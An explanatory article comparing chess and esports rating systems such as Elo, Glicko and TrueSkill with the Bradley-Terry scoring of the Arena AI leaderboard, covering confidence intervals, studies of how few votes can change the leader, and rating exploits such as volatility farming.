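# What chess and esports ratings reveal about crowdsourced AI leaderboards

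## How ratings are computed in chess and on model leaderboards

A rating system turns the results of many contests into one number per competitor, so that people can compare competitors who have never met and predict who would win if they did. The best known is the Elo system, which Arpad Elo, a physicist and strong chess player, developed for chess around 1960. It has since spread to Go, video games and other sports. Since 2023 researchers have applied the same mathematics to large language models, the AI programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

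The largest leaderboard of this kind is Arena, a website where anyone can type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. On 22 November 2026, its main text category had 9,241,799 votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). Arena ranks models by how often people preferred their answers and which models they were compared with, without using an answer key or a panel of examiners.

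### The Elo rating

Elo's system predicts a result before each game and corrects the ratings after it. The prediction is an expected score: the share of the points a player should take from an opponent, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, the expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. By convention, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, which sets the size of a rating point.

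After the game, the system compares the player's actual score S (1, 0.5 or 0) with the prediction:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

K is a constant that the chess federation chooses, and it limits how far one game can move a rating. Suppose K is 20 and a player rated 1500 beats a player rated 1700. The weaker player's expected score was 0.24, so the winner gains 20 × (1 − 0.24), or about 15 points, and rises to 1515, while the loser drops to 1685. A draw would have moved about 5 points in the same direction, because a draw counts as 0.5, which is more than 0.24. A loss would have lowered the weaker player's rating by only about 5 points. If that player does average 0.24 per game against such opponents, the occasional large gains and frequent small losses cancel out, and the rating stays about the same.

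The formula also converts any rating gap into an expected score, which is easier to judge. A player 200 points ahead has an expected score of about 76%, and one 100 points ahead about 64%. Gaps at the top of an AI leaderboard are usually far smaller. In the week of 9 to 15 November 2026, Google's new Gemini 4 Carbon entered Arena's text leaderboard in first place with 1526 points, ahead of another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, with 1522. These figures come from IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese technology news site's weekly digest of Arena's tables. A 4-point lead gives an expected score of 50.6%, so in a thousand votes between the two models, leaving ties aside, Carbon would win about 506 and lose 494.

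### The Bradley-Terry model

Underneath Elo's curve lies a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each entrant one fixed strength, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025), in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?*, write it with θ for strength:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θi − θj))

This is Elo's S-shaped curve in different units. Multiplying θ by 400 / ln 10 (about 173.7) converts it to Elo points.

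On any leaderboard built on this formula, rating gaps add up. If model A beats model B in 64% of votes, and B beats C in 64%, then A is 200 points above C and should beat it in 76% of votes, even if nobody has ever compared A with C. Arena depends on this because its 427 models form 90,951 possible pairs. If the votes were spread evenly, each pair would get only about a hundred, too few to rank the two models well on those votes alone. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1000 points to every entrant's score changes no prediction, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same fit.

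Elo updates and a Bradley-Terry fit are two ways of estimating these strengths. Elo processes games one at a time, in order, without revisiting earlier ones. A Bradley-Terry fit uses all the results at once and finds the strengths that make them most likely. Tang and colleagues measure a prediction p of a result o by its log loss, −(o ln p + (1 − o) ln(1 − p)), which is small when the prediction was confident and right and large when it was confident and wrong. An Elo update is one small step that reduces this loss for the latest game. A Bradley-Terry fit minimizes the total loss over all games, which happens when every entrant's actual points equal the points predicted from the fitted strengths.

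If two players start at 1500 with K at 20 and each beats the other once, Elo puts the winner of the second game about one point ahead, because beating an opponent who has just risen to 1510 earns slightly more than beating one at 1500. A Bradley-Terry fit rates the two equally because it ignores the order of games. Elo ratings with a constant K also never settle, because each new game still moves a player's rating by several points, no matter how many games they have played.

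LMSYS's launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), gives Elo ratings as the site's metric. Arena later dropped Elo's game-by-game update, which is better suited to players whose strength changes than to models whose version stays fixed. Arena's *FAQ* now describes a Bradley-Terry system based on all of the votes. To make the scores look familiar, a leaderboard rescales the fitted strengths to match Elo's scale and adds a constant. TTS Arena's *Ranking*, the documentation of a separate voting site for computer-generated speech, explains that the site centres its scores near 1500 so that they "read like familiar Elo scores". News reports, including IT之家's, still call Arena's scores Elo scores.

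Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each entrant a single rating, on eight collections of results, including chess, Go, tennis, StarCraft and an early set of Arena votes on 129 models. They added inputs that would be useless if the model's assumption held exactly. Predictions improved in all eight cases, so the assumption did not hold exactly in any of them. On the Arena votes, however, a single number per model predicted the next vote about as well as more complicated systems did. Elo's average log loss was 0.6607. A system that gives each entrant several numbers, and so can represent cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, had 0.6611. One that tracks the win rate of every pair had 0.6619. No system predicted individual votes very well, since always guessing 50% would give 0.693.

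### From a prompt to a published score

When a user submits a prompt to Arena, the site draws two models at random, hides their names and shows their answers side by side as Model A and Model B. The user can continue the conversation with both before voting. An explainer titled *Chatbot Arena* lists the voting buttons as "Model A is better", "Model B is better", "Tie" and "Both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the user votes. It then draws a new pair, even if the user stays in the same chat.

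Arena's *How It Works* calls this battle mode. The site also lets people compare two models they pick by name. It collects those votes for research but does not count them towards the public rankings, because a voter who knows the names may be voting for a brand.

Many visitors never enter battle mode and instead chat with one model of their choice. In March 2026, Arena began converting 10% of these sessions into battles between two randomly sampled models, and since 12 May the resulting votes have counted alongside votes from battle mode, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Arena discards the comparison if the user skips the choice, so every vote from this source has a winner. The prompts tend to be longer and harder than those in battle mode. Users also favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had been talking to. Arena now estimates both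 effects when it fits the scores and removes them.

Before fitting the ratings, Arena discards votes where an answer revealed the model's identity and votes from users whose voting patterns are statistically anomalous. It also discards the rare votes where the site matched a model against itself because it was serving that model through two different connections.

The surviving votes go into the Bradley-Terry fit. The program that runs the fit is public, and LMArena's announcement post, *Arena-Rank*, describes the main steps. The program gives extra weight where needed to treat models with fewer battles fairly. It also computes a confidence interval for each score, a range that reflects chance in which votes came in. An extended version of the fit handles style control, a correction for the effect of length and formatting on votes. The Bradley-Terry formula does not cover ties, so a tie is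 usually entered as half a win for each side, a convention borrowed from chess. If "both are bad" votes are entered the same way, a vote on two useless answers has the same effect on the scores as a tie between two excellent ones.

Once a model has thousands of votes, one more vote moves its score much less than one game moves a chess rating. In chess, with a K-factor of 20, a win over an equally rated opponent immediately adds 10 points. When a leaderboard fits scores to all votes together, one more win against an equal raises a model's score by roughly 350 divided by the number of votes it already has, if the other scores stay fixed. That is less than 0.1 points for a model with 4,000 votes and about 0.004 points for one with 80,000.

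### The standings in November 2026

The newest table with intervals and vote counts comes from IT之家 and covers 23 to 29 November 2026. Its top ten scores match those on Arena's own page of 22 November.

| Rank | Model | Developer | Score | Interval | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | Google | 1527 | ±10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | Google | 1520 | ±5 | 28,856 |
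| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | Google | 1512 | ±8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | Meta | 1512 | ±6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | Anthropic | 1507 | ±6 | 18,959 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | Anthropic | 1504 | ±4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | Anthropic | 1503 | ±3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 | ±8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | Anthropic | 1502 | ±5 | 22,920 |
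| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | Anthropic | 1501 | ±4 | 64,030 |

The word after each name is a setting for how much the model reasons before it answers, and Arena can list two settings of one model as separate entrants. The top ten are within 26 points of each other, so the leader has an expected score of about 54% against the model in tenth place. The differences become easy to notice further down the list, where Granite 4.1 8B, a small and very cheap model, has 1305 points. Carbon should beat it in about 78% of votes.

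Carbon's lead over Argon grew from 4 points in mid-November to 5 on Arena's page of 18 November and 7 by 22 November. IT之家 recorded that Carbon's vote count fell from 4,273 to 4,262 between the first week and the next. Its score still rose by one point, while Argon received more than 6,000 additional votes and lost two points. A chess player who doesn't play keeps the same Elo rating, but when scores are fitted to all votes, a model's score can shift because of votes on other models, since each new result changes the estimate of how strong its past opponents were.

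Arena runs separate leaderboards for building websites, searching the web, generating images and several other tasks. Each rests on its own votes, so a model's rating on one board can't be compared with another model's rating on a different board. In the same week, Claude Fable 5.2 at its xHigh setting led the web development board with 1822 points. Gemini 4 Carbon had 1769 on that board, a gap of 53 points, which gives the Anthropic model an expected score of about 58%. On the text board, where Anthropic's model runs at a different setting, Carbon led by 25 points. Arena's newer leaderboard for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, reports percentages instead of ratings, based on how working sessions went.

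### Why the ranking matters commercially

Arena began in 2023 as a student project in the LMSYS research group at the University of California, Berkeley. It was first called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, a name it still used after it became a company. It makes money by selling evaluations, which draw on the same community of voters, to firms that build or buy AI models. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reports that annualised revenue (the recent pace of sales scaled up to a full year) passed $100 million within eight months of the service's launch. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, adds that revenue had more than tripled since December 2025 and that it depends on how much customers use the service. Arena's chief executive acknowledged that this revenue is not recurring, so the $100 million reflects current demand rather than yearly payments that customers have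 committed to.

Developers of AI models are therefore both Arena's customers and its entrants. Before a launch, Arena lets them enter unreleased models in battles under code names, and the public votes without knowing what the models are. Taking first place also attracts press coverage. When Carbon debuted, IT之家 announced a new king from Google at the top of the table, though the same article noted that the 4-point lead was within the margin of error and counted the two models as joint first.

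### Players, games and referees

Tang and colleagues treat Arena as a game in which language models compete and human judgment decides the outcome. Most of the comparison with chess is straightforward. A model is a player, a vote is a game, and a score is a rating that holds within one pool of entrants. Chess federations and game companies have dealt with sparse data, changing players, uneven pairings and rating scales that drift. Arena can have all of these problems too, and the same remedies could be tried there.

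Chess and Arena differ in how they decide a winner. The rules of chess determine the result, and an arbiter enforces them without judging who played better. On Arena, the voter judges which answer is better by whatever standard they like, and the next voter may apply a different standard to the same two answers. The voter usually sets the task as well. Every game of standard chess starts from the same position, whereas one Arena vote may concern a question about cabbage and the next a proof in algebra, and a model that is good at one may be poor at the other. Like a chess rating, an Arena score can change because the competitor or its opposition changed, but it can also change because different people voted or because they asked for different things.

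## How sure a rating is

An Elo rating is a single number that doesn't show how many games it is based on. A chess player who scores 50% against opponents rated 1500 will end up near 1500 whether the record covers ten games or a thousand, though the longer record is much better evidence of the player's strength.

### Provisional ratings and Glicko

Chess has traditionally dealt with uncertain ratings by labeling them provisional until the player has completed a fixed number of games. Herbrich, Minka and Graepel's *TrueSkill* gives 20 as a typical number. The label is crude, because a rating is only slightly more reliable after 20 games than after 19.

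The statistician Mark Glickman designed the Glicko system, which gives each player a rating and a rating deviation (RD), the standard deviation of the estimate. The player's true strength should lie within about two RDs of the rating 95% of the time. A newcomer starts at 1500 with an RD of 350, which gives a range of about 800 to 2200.

The RD also sets the size of each update. For a single game, Glicko keeps Elo's rule but replaces the constant K with a value calculated for that player and that game:

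K = q × g / (1/RD² + 1/d²)

Here q is ln 10 / 400, or about 0.00576. The factor g is 1 / √(1 + 3q²R²/π²), where R is the opponent's RD. It is close to 1 when the opponent's rating is well established and smaller when it is uncertain, and it multiplies the rating gap in the expected score E. The game adds 1/d² = q²g²E(1 − E) of information about the player's rating to the 1/RD² from before the game. The player's new RD is 1 / √(1/RD² + 1/d²), so every game makes it smaller.

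Suppose a newcomer (1500, RD 350) and a veteran (1500, RD 50) each beat the same opponent, who is also rated 1500 with an RD of 50. The newcomer's K is 350, so the win adds 175 points, while the veteran's K is 14, so the win adds 7. The newcomer's RD drops from 350 to 248, and the veteran's from 50 to 49.5. The veteran would have gained only 5 points by beating the newcomer, because a win over someone of unknown strength is weaker evidence.

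When a player stops competing, Glicko increases their rating deviation (RD) again. A later version, Glicko-2, adds a measure of how erratic each player's strength is.

### TrueSkill's cautious score

Microsoft published TrueSkill in 2006 for Xbox Live, its online gaming service, where many matches involve teams or more than two players. Like Glicko, it stores two numbers per player: a mean μ, the best estimate of skill, and a spread σ, the uncertainty. The public leaderboard shows μ − 3σ, a level that the player's real skill almost certainly exceeds. A new player has a mean of 25 and a spread of about 8.3, so everybody starts at zero.

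Microsoft Research gives an example in which eight new players meet in one match. The winner's mean rises from 25 to 36.8 and the spread falls to 5.7, giving a displayed score of 19.5. The fifth-place player's mean drops to 23.7, but the displayed score rises from 0 to 9 because the spread shrinks to 4.9, which makes very low skill fairly unlikely. Spreads shrink most for players in the middle of the field, because having opponents both above and below them narrows the estimate of their skill.

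Microsoft estimates that TrueSkill needs at least 12 games per player to find someone's level in one-on-one play, and 91 when two teams of eight meet, because a team's result reveals little about each member. The real numbers can be up to three times higher. Herbrich and colleagues compared TrueSkill with Elo on thousands of test games of the shooter Halo 2. Across all one-on-one games, TrueSkill predicted the wrong winner slightly less often than Elo, 32.4% of the time versus 33.2%. The gap was wider when each system predicted the games that the other rated as most evenly matched. TrueSkill was wrong in 30.8% of its set and Elo in 40.6%.

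The cautious score keeps lucky newcomers off the top of the table. A player who wins the first few games may have a high mean, but has to keep playing to bring the spread down.

### How Arena makes its intervals

Arena publishes each model's score with a 95% confidence interval. It used to estimate the interval by bootstrapping. It drew votes at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, and refitted the scores, then did this many times to see how much each score varied. LMArena reports that its current program calculates the interval directly with a formula, which is much faster.

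A rating's margin of error depends on how many votes the model has and how evenly matched it is with its opponents. A vote between two models carries information p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one of them wins, and this is largest, at 0.25, when the models are equal. As a rough estimate, a model with n votes against equally strong opponents therefore has a standard error of 2/√n on the Bradley-Terry scale, or about 347/√n in Elo points. Its 95% margin is about 680/√n, so halving the margin takes four times as many votes. For Gemini 4 Carbon, with 4,255 votes, this gives ±10, the same as the published figure. For Claude Opus 4.6, with 84,109 votes, it gives ±2.3, compared with a published ±3.

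Arena's policy page, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a model to have at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, which gives its rating a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way. By the same formula, a chess rating estimated from 20 games alone would have a margin of about 150 points, or somewhat less in practice because draws make results less variable. Arena's entry requirement is thus much stricter than the one for a full chess rating, but its top ten models are only 26 points apart.

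Arena introduced the label "preliminary" in September 2025. It applies to scores from votes that a model received under a code name before its release, and stays until enough new votes have come in. Unlike "provisional" in chess, it can apply to a score with a narrow interval, because the doubt is about when the votes came in rather than how many there were.

### Ranks when intervals overlap

Arena's older rule ranked a model at one plus the number of models whose intervals lay entirely above its own, so models with overlapping intervals could share first place. Arena now gives two figures. The raw rank is the model's position by score, with no ties. The rank spread is the range of positions that the intervals allow. The best position is still calculated by the old rule, and the worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of this model's interval.

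In the table for late November 2026, Carbon's interval runs from 1517 to 1537. No other model's interval lies entirely above it, so Carbon's best rank is 1. The intervals of Gemini 4 Argon, Gemini 4 Neon and Muse Wonder end above 1517, so Carbon's worst rank among the ten listed models is 4. Those three models also have a best rank of 1, though Muse Wonder's interval overlaps Carbon's by only one point, which could be due to rounding. Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, has a best rank of 3.

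First place is sometimes clear. In a sample that LMArena ran on votes released in July 2025, the bottom of Gemini 2.5 Pro's interval was almost 4 points above the top of the next model's.

Requiring that two intervals not overlap is a strict test. If two models each have a margin of 5 points and are 8 points apart, their intervals overlap, but the margin on the difference between them is only about 7 (the square root of 5² + 5²), so the gap is probably real. Carbon's 7-point lead over Argon fails this looser test too, because their margins of 10 and 5 combine to about 11. Two models 7 points apart would each need around 38,000 votes to be separated under Arena's rule.

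TrueSkill's rule would have put Carbon and Argon both at about 1512. It subtracts three standard deviations, which is about one and a half times a 95% margin, so Carbon would lose 15 points and Argon 8. Carbon's first place depends on Arena's choice to sort by the central estimate.

### Errors that more votes do not remove

A confidence interval covers only chance. It does not cover bias, an error that pushes every batch of votes in the same direction.

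Suppose two models are equally good, but some quirk of the site gives one of them 51% of the votes. That puts its score 7 points above the other's. With 1,000 votes the margin of error is about 20 points, so the interval still includes the correct difference of zero. With 40,000 votes the margin is about 3.4 points, so the interval excludes zero and the wrong score looks more certain.

Arena had this problem with votes from converted chat sessions. It reported that these votes narrowed the intervals but were biased by answer position and company loyalty. Collecting more of the same votes would not have removed these biases, which Arena could correct for only because it had noticed them.

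The intervals may also understate sampling error. Bootstrapping treats every vote as an independent draw from the population of interest, but on Arena the same person may vote many times. A thousand votes from fifty people provide less information about the public's preferences than one vote each from a thousand people.

### How few votes can change the leader

Two research groups have also tested the rankings by looking for the smallest set of votes whose removal would put a different model first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, used 57,477 votes that Arena had made public. Trying every possible subset would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models, removed the votes that contributed most, and fitted all the scores again to check that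 the order had changed.

Removing two votes, about 0.003% of the total, was enough to swap the top two models, both preview versions of GPT-4. In each of those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker open model. One user asked how to package Python code and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects. The researchers used GPT-5.1 as a judge, and both times it picked GPT-4's answer as the one a typical user would have preferred. The paper is inconsistent about which GPT-4 version led at the start, but deleting a model's defeats raises its score, so GPT-4-0125-preview must have moved up. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* quotes the senior author, Tamara Broderick, as suggesting that the voters may have clicked the wrong button or not been paying attention.

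An upset like this affects a rating more than an ordinary vote does. For a model with 5,000 votes, removing a loss in a match it had a 90% chance of winning raises its rating by about 0.12 points. Two such removals can reverse a lead of about a quarter of a point, which corresponds to an expected score of 50.04%. The two GPT-4 versions were effectively tied. When Huang and colleagues removed every vote on one of them, the remaining leader had a more distant rival, and they then had to remove 38 votes to change first place.

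In May 2026, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi repeated the test on the same Arena votes and six other collections of results (*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*). They also tried reversing votes, so that the loser became the winner. The table shows how many changes each group needed to put a new entrant first.

| Data | Results | Removals, Huang and colleagues | Removals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues | Reversals, Oyarhoseini and colleagues |
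|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Arena, AI judges | 49,938 | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| NBA basketball | 109,892 | 17 | 24 | 15 |
| Arena, questions about images | about 29,850 | 28 | 50 | 25 |
| Arena, website building | 10,501 | 18 | 179 | 12 |
| Men's tennis | 278 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| MT-Bench, human experts | 3,355 | 92 | 92 | 46 |

Neither paper explains why the removal counts differ. The most likely reason is that the two groups used different approximations to choose which votes to remove. Refitting the scores proves that a given set of removals works, but not that it is the smallest such set. The row for website building supports this explanation. Reversing a vote between equally rated models has the same effect as removing two votes, and in most rows the number of reversals is about half the number of removals. For website building, 12 reversals were enough but the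 same search needed 179 removals, even though Huang and colleagues had already found a set of 18. The lower count in each row is therefore the better estimate of the minimum, which could be lower still.

### What the removal counts mean

The basketball row shows that a ranking can be fragile at the top even without crowd voting. Points decide an NBA game, yet removing 24 of 109,892 games (0.02%) changed the top team. Huang and colleagues' figure of 17 is an even smaller share. The data cover all NBA seasons, though, so each team has one strength for its whole history, and the best teams end up close together. Arena's ranking was fragile for the same reason, because its leaders were also nearly level.

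The ranking from MT-Bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and votes mostly from graduate students, was much more robust. Changing its leader from GPT-4 to Claude v1 required removing 92 votes, or 2.74% of the total. Huang and colleagues suggest that the expert voters and better questions made the difference. That may be true, but MT-Bench also compares only six models, and the gap at the top was wider. When AI judges replaced the experts, changing the leader still required removing 1.67% of the votes, which suggests that the experts were not the main reason.

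Percentages can also make a small dataset look more robust than it is. The figure is 2.16% for the tennis data and 0.003% for Arena's, but 2.16% of 278 tennis matches is only six matches. The higher percentage is not a reason to trust a ranking based on 278 matches more than one based on 57,477.

One objection to both studies is that the researchers chose which votes to remove, whereas real errors do not fall only on the votes that most affect the ranking. Huang and colleagues tested this themselves by deleting a random 1% of the Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 runs. The leader kept first place in 77 of them. When they deleted 0.1%, the leader stayed first 97% of the time. In the other collections, the leader kept first place after every random deletion of 1%.

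The reply is right that two bad votes are unlikely to decide first place by accident. An election won by two votes would also have had a different result without two well-chosen ballots, and that alone doesn't make the count unreliable. But the random test gives the critics some support too, because the leader lost first place in 23 of 100 runs when 1% of the votes were removed, so its lead is not secure.

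Taking the intervals into account makes the rankings harder to change. Under Arena's older rule of shared ranks, Huang and colleagues had to remove 29 votes instead of 2 before another model joined the group in first place. Oyarhoseini and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the lower model to rise until its whole interval lay above the other's. Across their collections, this took about 13 times as many changes on average as a simple swap. They ran the test at a different boundary in each ranking, so the average does not describe first place. Between ranks 22 and 23 on Arena, a swap took 2 removals and a clear separation took 19. Nineteen votes are only 0.03% of the total, so the intervals offer only a little protection against well-chosen removals.

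The overall order is much steadier than the top place. Thirty well-chosen reversals lowered Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they match, to about 0.985. This means that only about 15 of the 2,016 pairs among the 64 models changed order. Random changes had almost no effect.

Removing a whole model changes the ranking more. Oyarhoseini and colleagues looked in each collection for the entrant whose removal would disturb the ranking most, then deleted it along with all its results. On Arena, this removed 6.2% of the votes and moved 28 of the remaining models, one of them by ten places. Five places in the top ten changed. In basketball, removing one team and 0.5% of the games moved 27 teams, one by 13 places. Entrants with many matches tended to affect the ranking most, because they link so many of the others. A leaderboard that retires a model can avoid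 this kind of shift by keeping the model's old votes when it calculates ratings.

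## Players and models that change

Chess players improve, age, take breaks and have bad days, so the designer of a rating system must choose how much weight to give old results. Giving them less weight helps ratings keep up with real changes in a player's skill, but also makes the ratings more sensitive to luck.

### The K-factor

In Elo's system, the constant K, or K-factor, sets this balance. Bodwin and Zhang compare K to the pot in a gambling game (*Opponent Indifference in Rating Systems*, 2022). The favourite puts in more points than the underdog, and the winner takes them all. A bigger pot moves both ratings faster.

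*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives the usual values of K in chess as 16 for experienced players and 32 for novices. If a player suddenly becomes 100 points stronger and keeps meeting opponents of about the same level, the rating needs about 30 games to make up half of the difference when K is 16, and about 15 when K is 32. But a higher K also makes the rating noisier. Even when a player's strength doesn't change, random results move the rating around its correct value, with a standard deviation of about 37 points when K is 16 and about 53 points, or roughly 40% more, when K is 32. Both figures are lower if there are many draws.

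### Ratings that become less certain

Glicko varies the speed from player to player through the rating deviation (RD), which grows as time passes. Glickman, in *Glicko-Boost*, gives the original monthly rule:

new RD = √(RD² + c²), up to a maximum of 350

The constant c reflects how much players' strength tends to change in a month. If an RD of 50 should take 100 months to rise back to 350, c is about 35. With that value, a player with an RD of 50 who stops playing for a year returns with an RD of 130. A win over an equally rated opponent with an RD of 50 then adds about 42 points to their rating, compared with 7 before the break.

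This works for players who have been away, but not for a teenager who plays every week and is improving fast, because frequent games keep the teenager's RD low and the rating lags. Glicko-2 therefore adds a third number, volatility, which controls how much the RD grows between rating periods (batches of games processed together). A new player's volatility is usually 0.06, equivalent to a c of about 10 Elo points. It rises after surprising results and falls when results are close to the predictions. *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* (Glickman, 2000) explains that a run of surprising results may mean the player's skill has changed, so the rating should move further than usual.

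Glicko-Boost, which Glickman later entered in a chess-rating competition, uses a simpler rule. If a player's monthly score is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the expected score, the system raises the player's rating deviation (RD) and recalculates that month's rating. In Glickman's example, a player rated 2075 scores 5.5 out of 6 against opponents rated between 2250 and 2300. Without the boost, the player's new rating would be 2265. The boost raises the RD from 120 to 153, which brings the new rating to 2330.

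### Rating a whole career at once

Elo and Glicko never go back to correct an old rating. If you lose to an unknown newcomer who turns out to be a future champion, you lose more points than you should, and later evidence about the newcomer does not restore them.

Rémi Coulom's Whole-History Rating (2008) and TrueSkill Through Time (2007), an extension of Microsoft's system, estimate a curve of each player's strength over an entire career. They fit these curves to all the results together, treating sudden jumps in strength as unlikely. Later games can therefore change the estimate of a player's strength years earlier. Glicko-Boost does this on a small scale by calculating each month twice, using the opponents' updated ratings the second time. In Glickman's example, one player drops from 2255 to 2051 in the first pass but only to 2075 in the second, because some opponents had also played better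 than their ratings suggested.

The drawback for players is that their past ratings keep changing. A chess federation that awards titles or tournament places by rating needs ratings that are final when published.

Arena's Bradley-Terry fit is, in effect, a career curve that has to be flat.

### Evidence beyond the result

A rating system can learn faster if it uses more information from each game. The original TrueSkill uses only who won. *TrueSkill 2* (Minka, Cleven and Zaykov, 2018) added each player's experience, kills, frequency of quitting, squad membership and skill in the game's other modes. On historical matches from the shooter Halo 5, TrueSkill 2 predicted the winner 68% of the time, compared with 52% for the original. The original's accuracy was close to chance probably in part because Halo's matchmaking tries to make the teams equal.

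Such a system risks changing what players try to do. If kills raise a rating, players have a reason to chase kills even when the team needs something else.

Chess engines can grade every move, which suggests another source of evidence. Zhou, Fu and Yang (2026), in *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess*, published a system called DD-Elo in June 2026. It works as follows:

- The engine Stockfish measures how much each move worsens the player's position compared with the best move available.
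- DD-Elo compares that loss with what is normal for the player's rating, and adds up the evidence from both players' moves.
- When the total reaches a threshold in either direction, DD-Elo records a fixed correction to the rating.
- The corrections are added to the ordinary Elo rating and fade over later games.

The researchers used about 10 million Lichess games from January 2019 to test whether DD-Elo reflected a change sooner than Elo when a player's rating was steadily rising or falling. DD-Elo reached each new rating level 0.28 games earlier on average, which is tiny compared with the 15 to 30 games an Elo rating can take to make up half of a change. Its corrections were in the right direction 53.4% of the time, though the larger ones were right more often. The researchers defined the right direction using smoothed Elo ratings, so the study tested how well DD-Elo anticipates Elo, not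 how well it tracks real skill.

### Losing on purpose

Volatility creates a loophole, because a player can raise it deliberately. The best-known case comes from the Battle League in the mobile game Pokémon Go. Its developer, Niantic, did not publish the rating formula, but players worked out that it behaved like Glicko-2. Norbe.7630 (2021), a member of the Guild Wars 2 forum, reposted a player's analysis of the exploit, known as volatility farming:

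1. The player loses on purpose until the rating is far below their real level.
2. Against much weaker opponents, they can now win or lose at will. They alternate between winning every game in a set and losing every game, which raises their volatility and RD while the rating stays roughly level.
3. They start playing properly and climb back to their real level. The RD falls more slowly than the rating rises, so it is still very high when they get there.
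4. A winning streak then carries them far above their real level.

A high RD makes rating losses bigger as well as gains, so the trick produces large swings. A player can still use it to climb a leaderboard by stopping at the top of a swing.

Ebtekar and Liu (2021), in *An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions*, discuss the same flaw in Topcoder, a programming contest site whose formula also tracks volatility. On the rival site Codeforces, Ebtekar, who posts as EbTech, described a simulation that applied Topcoder's formula to the real Codeforces results of a top programmer known as tourist. The simulated tourist competed normally for 45 rounds. For the next 45, he finished last on purpose whenever his rating was above 2975, and then he competed normally for 15 more. Throwing contests raised his final simulated rating by 523 points, to 3807 from the 3284 he would have reached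 by always doing his best.

Some sites and games limit the damage without replacing their formula. *Lichess ratings are not Glicko-2*, a post by a Lichess contributor, explains that the site lowered the maximum RD for appearing on its leaderboards. This should also keep out volatility farmers, because their method depends on a high RD. According to a reply in the Guild Wars 2 thread, the game sets upper and lower limits on both RD and volatility.

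Ebtekar and Liu's solution, Elo-MMR, removes the incentive. It converts a player's place in each contest into a performance score, the level of skill that would normally produce that result. The player's rating is a kind of average of these scores, in which contests count for less as they get older. A bad result always lowers the average, and how quickly old contests lose weight does not depend on the results. Ebtekar and Liu proved that finishing lower in any past contest can never give a player a higher rating today, if the player enters the same contests and everyone else's results stay the same.

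Elo-MMR still changes ratings faster for erratic players. It limits the effect of scores far from a player's current rating, so scattered results fix the rating less firmly, and a new result can shift it further. In tests on real contests, Elo-MMR predicted results about as well as existing systems or better.

Volatility farming would not work on Arena, because its scoring method has no volatility parameter and turning one of a model's wins into a loss always lowers that model's score.

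### Why Arena stopped using Elo

Elo's noise and dependence on vote order bring no benefit when a model never changes. The blog tutorial *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system (2024)* shows an example from Arena's own code in which processing the same votes in reverse order produces different ratings.

Boubdir and colleagues measured this effect with simulated votes. They generated 1,000 results between two models, shuffled them up to 10,000 times and calculated Elo ratings for each order. When one model won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When the models were nearly equal, their ratings kept crossing, and a higher K made this worse. Averaging over at least 100 orders gave much steadier ratings.

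In another simulation, model A beat model B 75% of the time, and B beat model C 51% of the time. The correct gap between B and C is therefore 7 points in B's favour. This is what Elo produced:

| K | One order of votes | Average of 100 orders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | C ahead by 23 | C ahead by 19 |
| 16 | B ahead by 67 | B ahead by 8 |

A single run with K at 16 exaggerated the gap almost tenfold. With K at 1, even the average over many reorderings put the wrong model ahead, most likely because the ratings moved so slowly that they were still far from their final values after the last vote. Only averaging many reorderings with the larger K came close to the true gap.

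A Bradley-Terry fit needs no K-factor and no reordering of votes. When Arena announced the switch in December 2023, it said the new method assumes a model's performance does not change, and that it expected better rankings and estimates of their uncertainty. The improvement matters most at the top of the table, where ten models are within 26 points of each other and their order would keep changing under Elo ratings with a standard deviation of 37 points.

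### When a model does not stay the same

The assumption of fixed strength is reasonable for a frozen model, such as downloadable weights or a dated snapshot that the developer promises not to alter. Its win rate can still shift if voters' standards change.

Many models on Arena run on a company's servers, and Arena sends them prompts over the internet. The company can replace the model behind a name, change its system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's question) or alter how long it reasons before answering. It can also switch to a version that uses less precise numbers, which is cheaper to run. Arena warned in the same announcement that the behaviour of hosted models "can change without notice", and said it tries to request a specific version where the company offers one.

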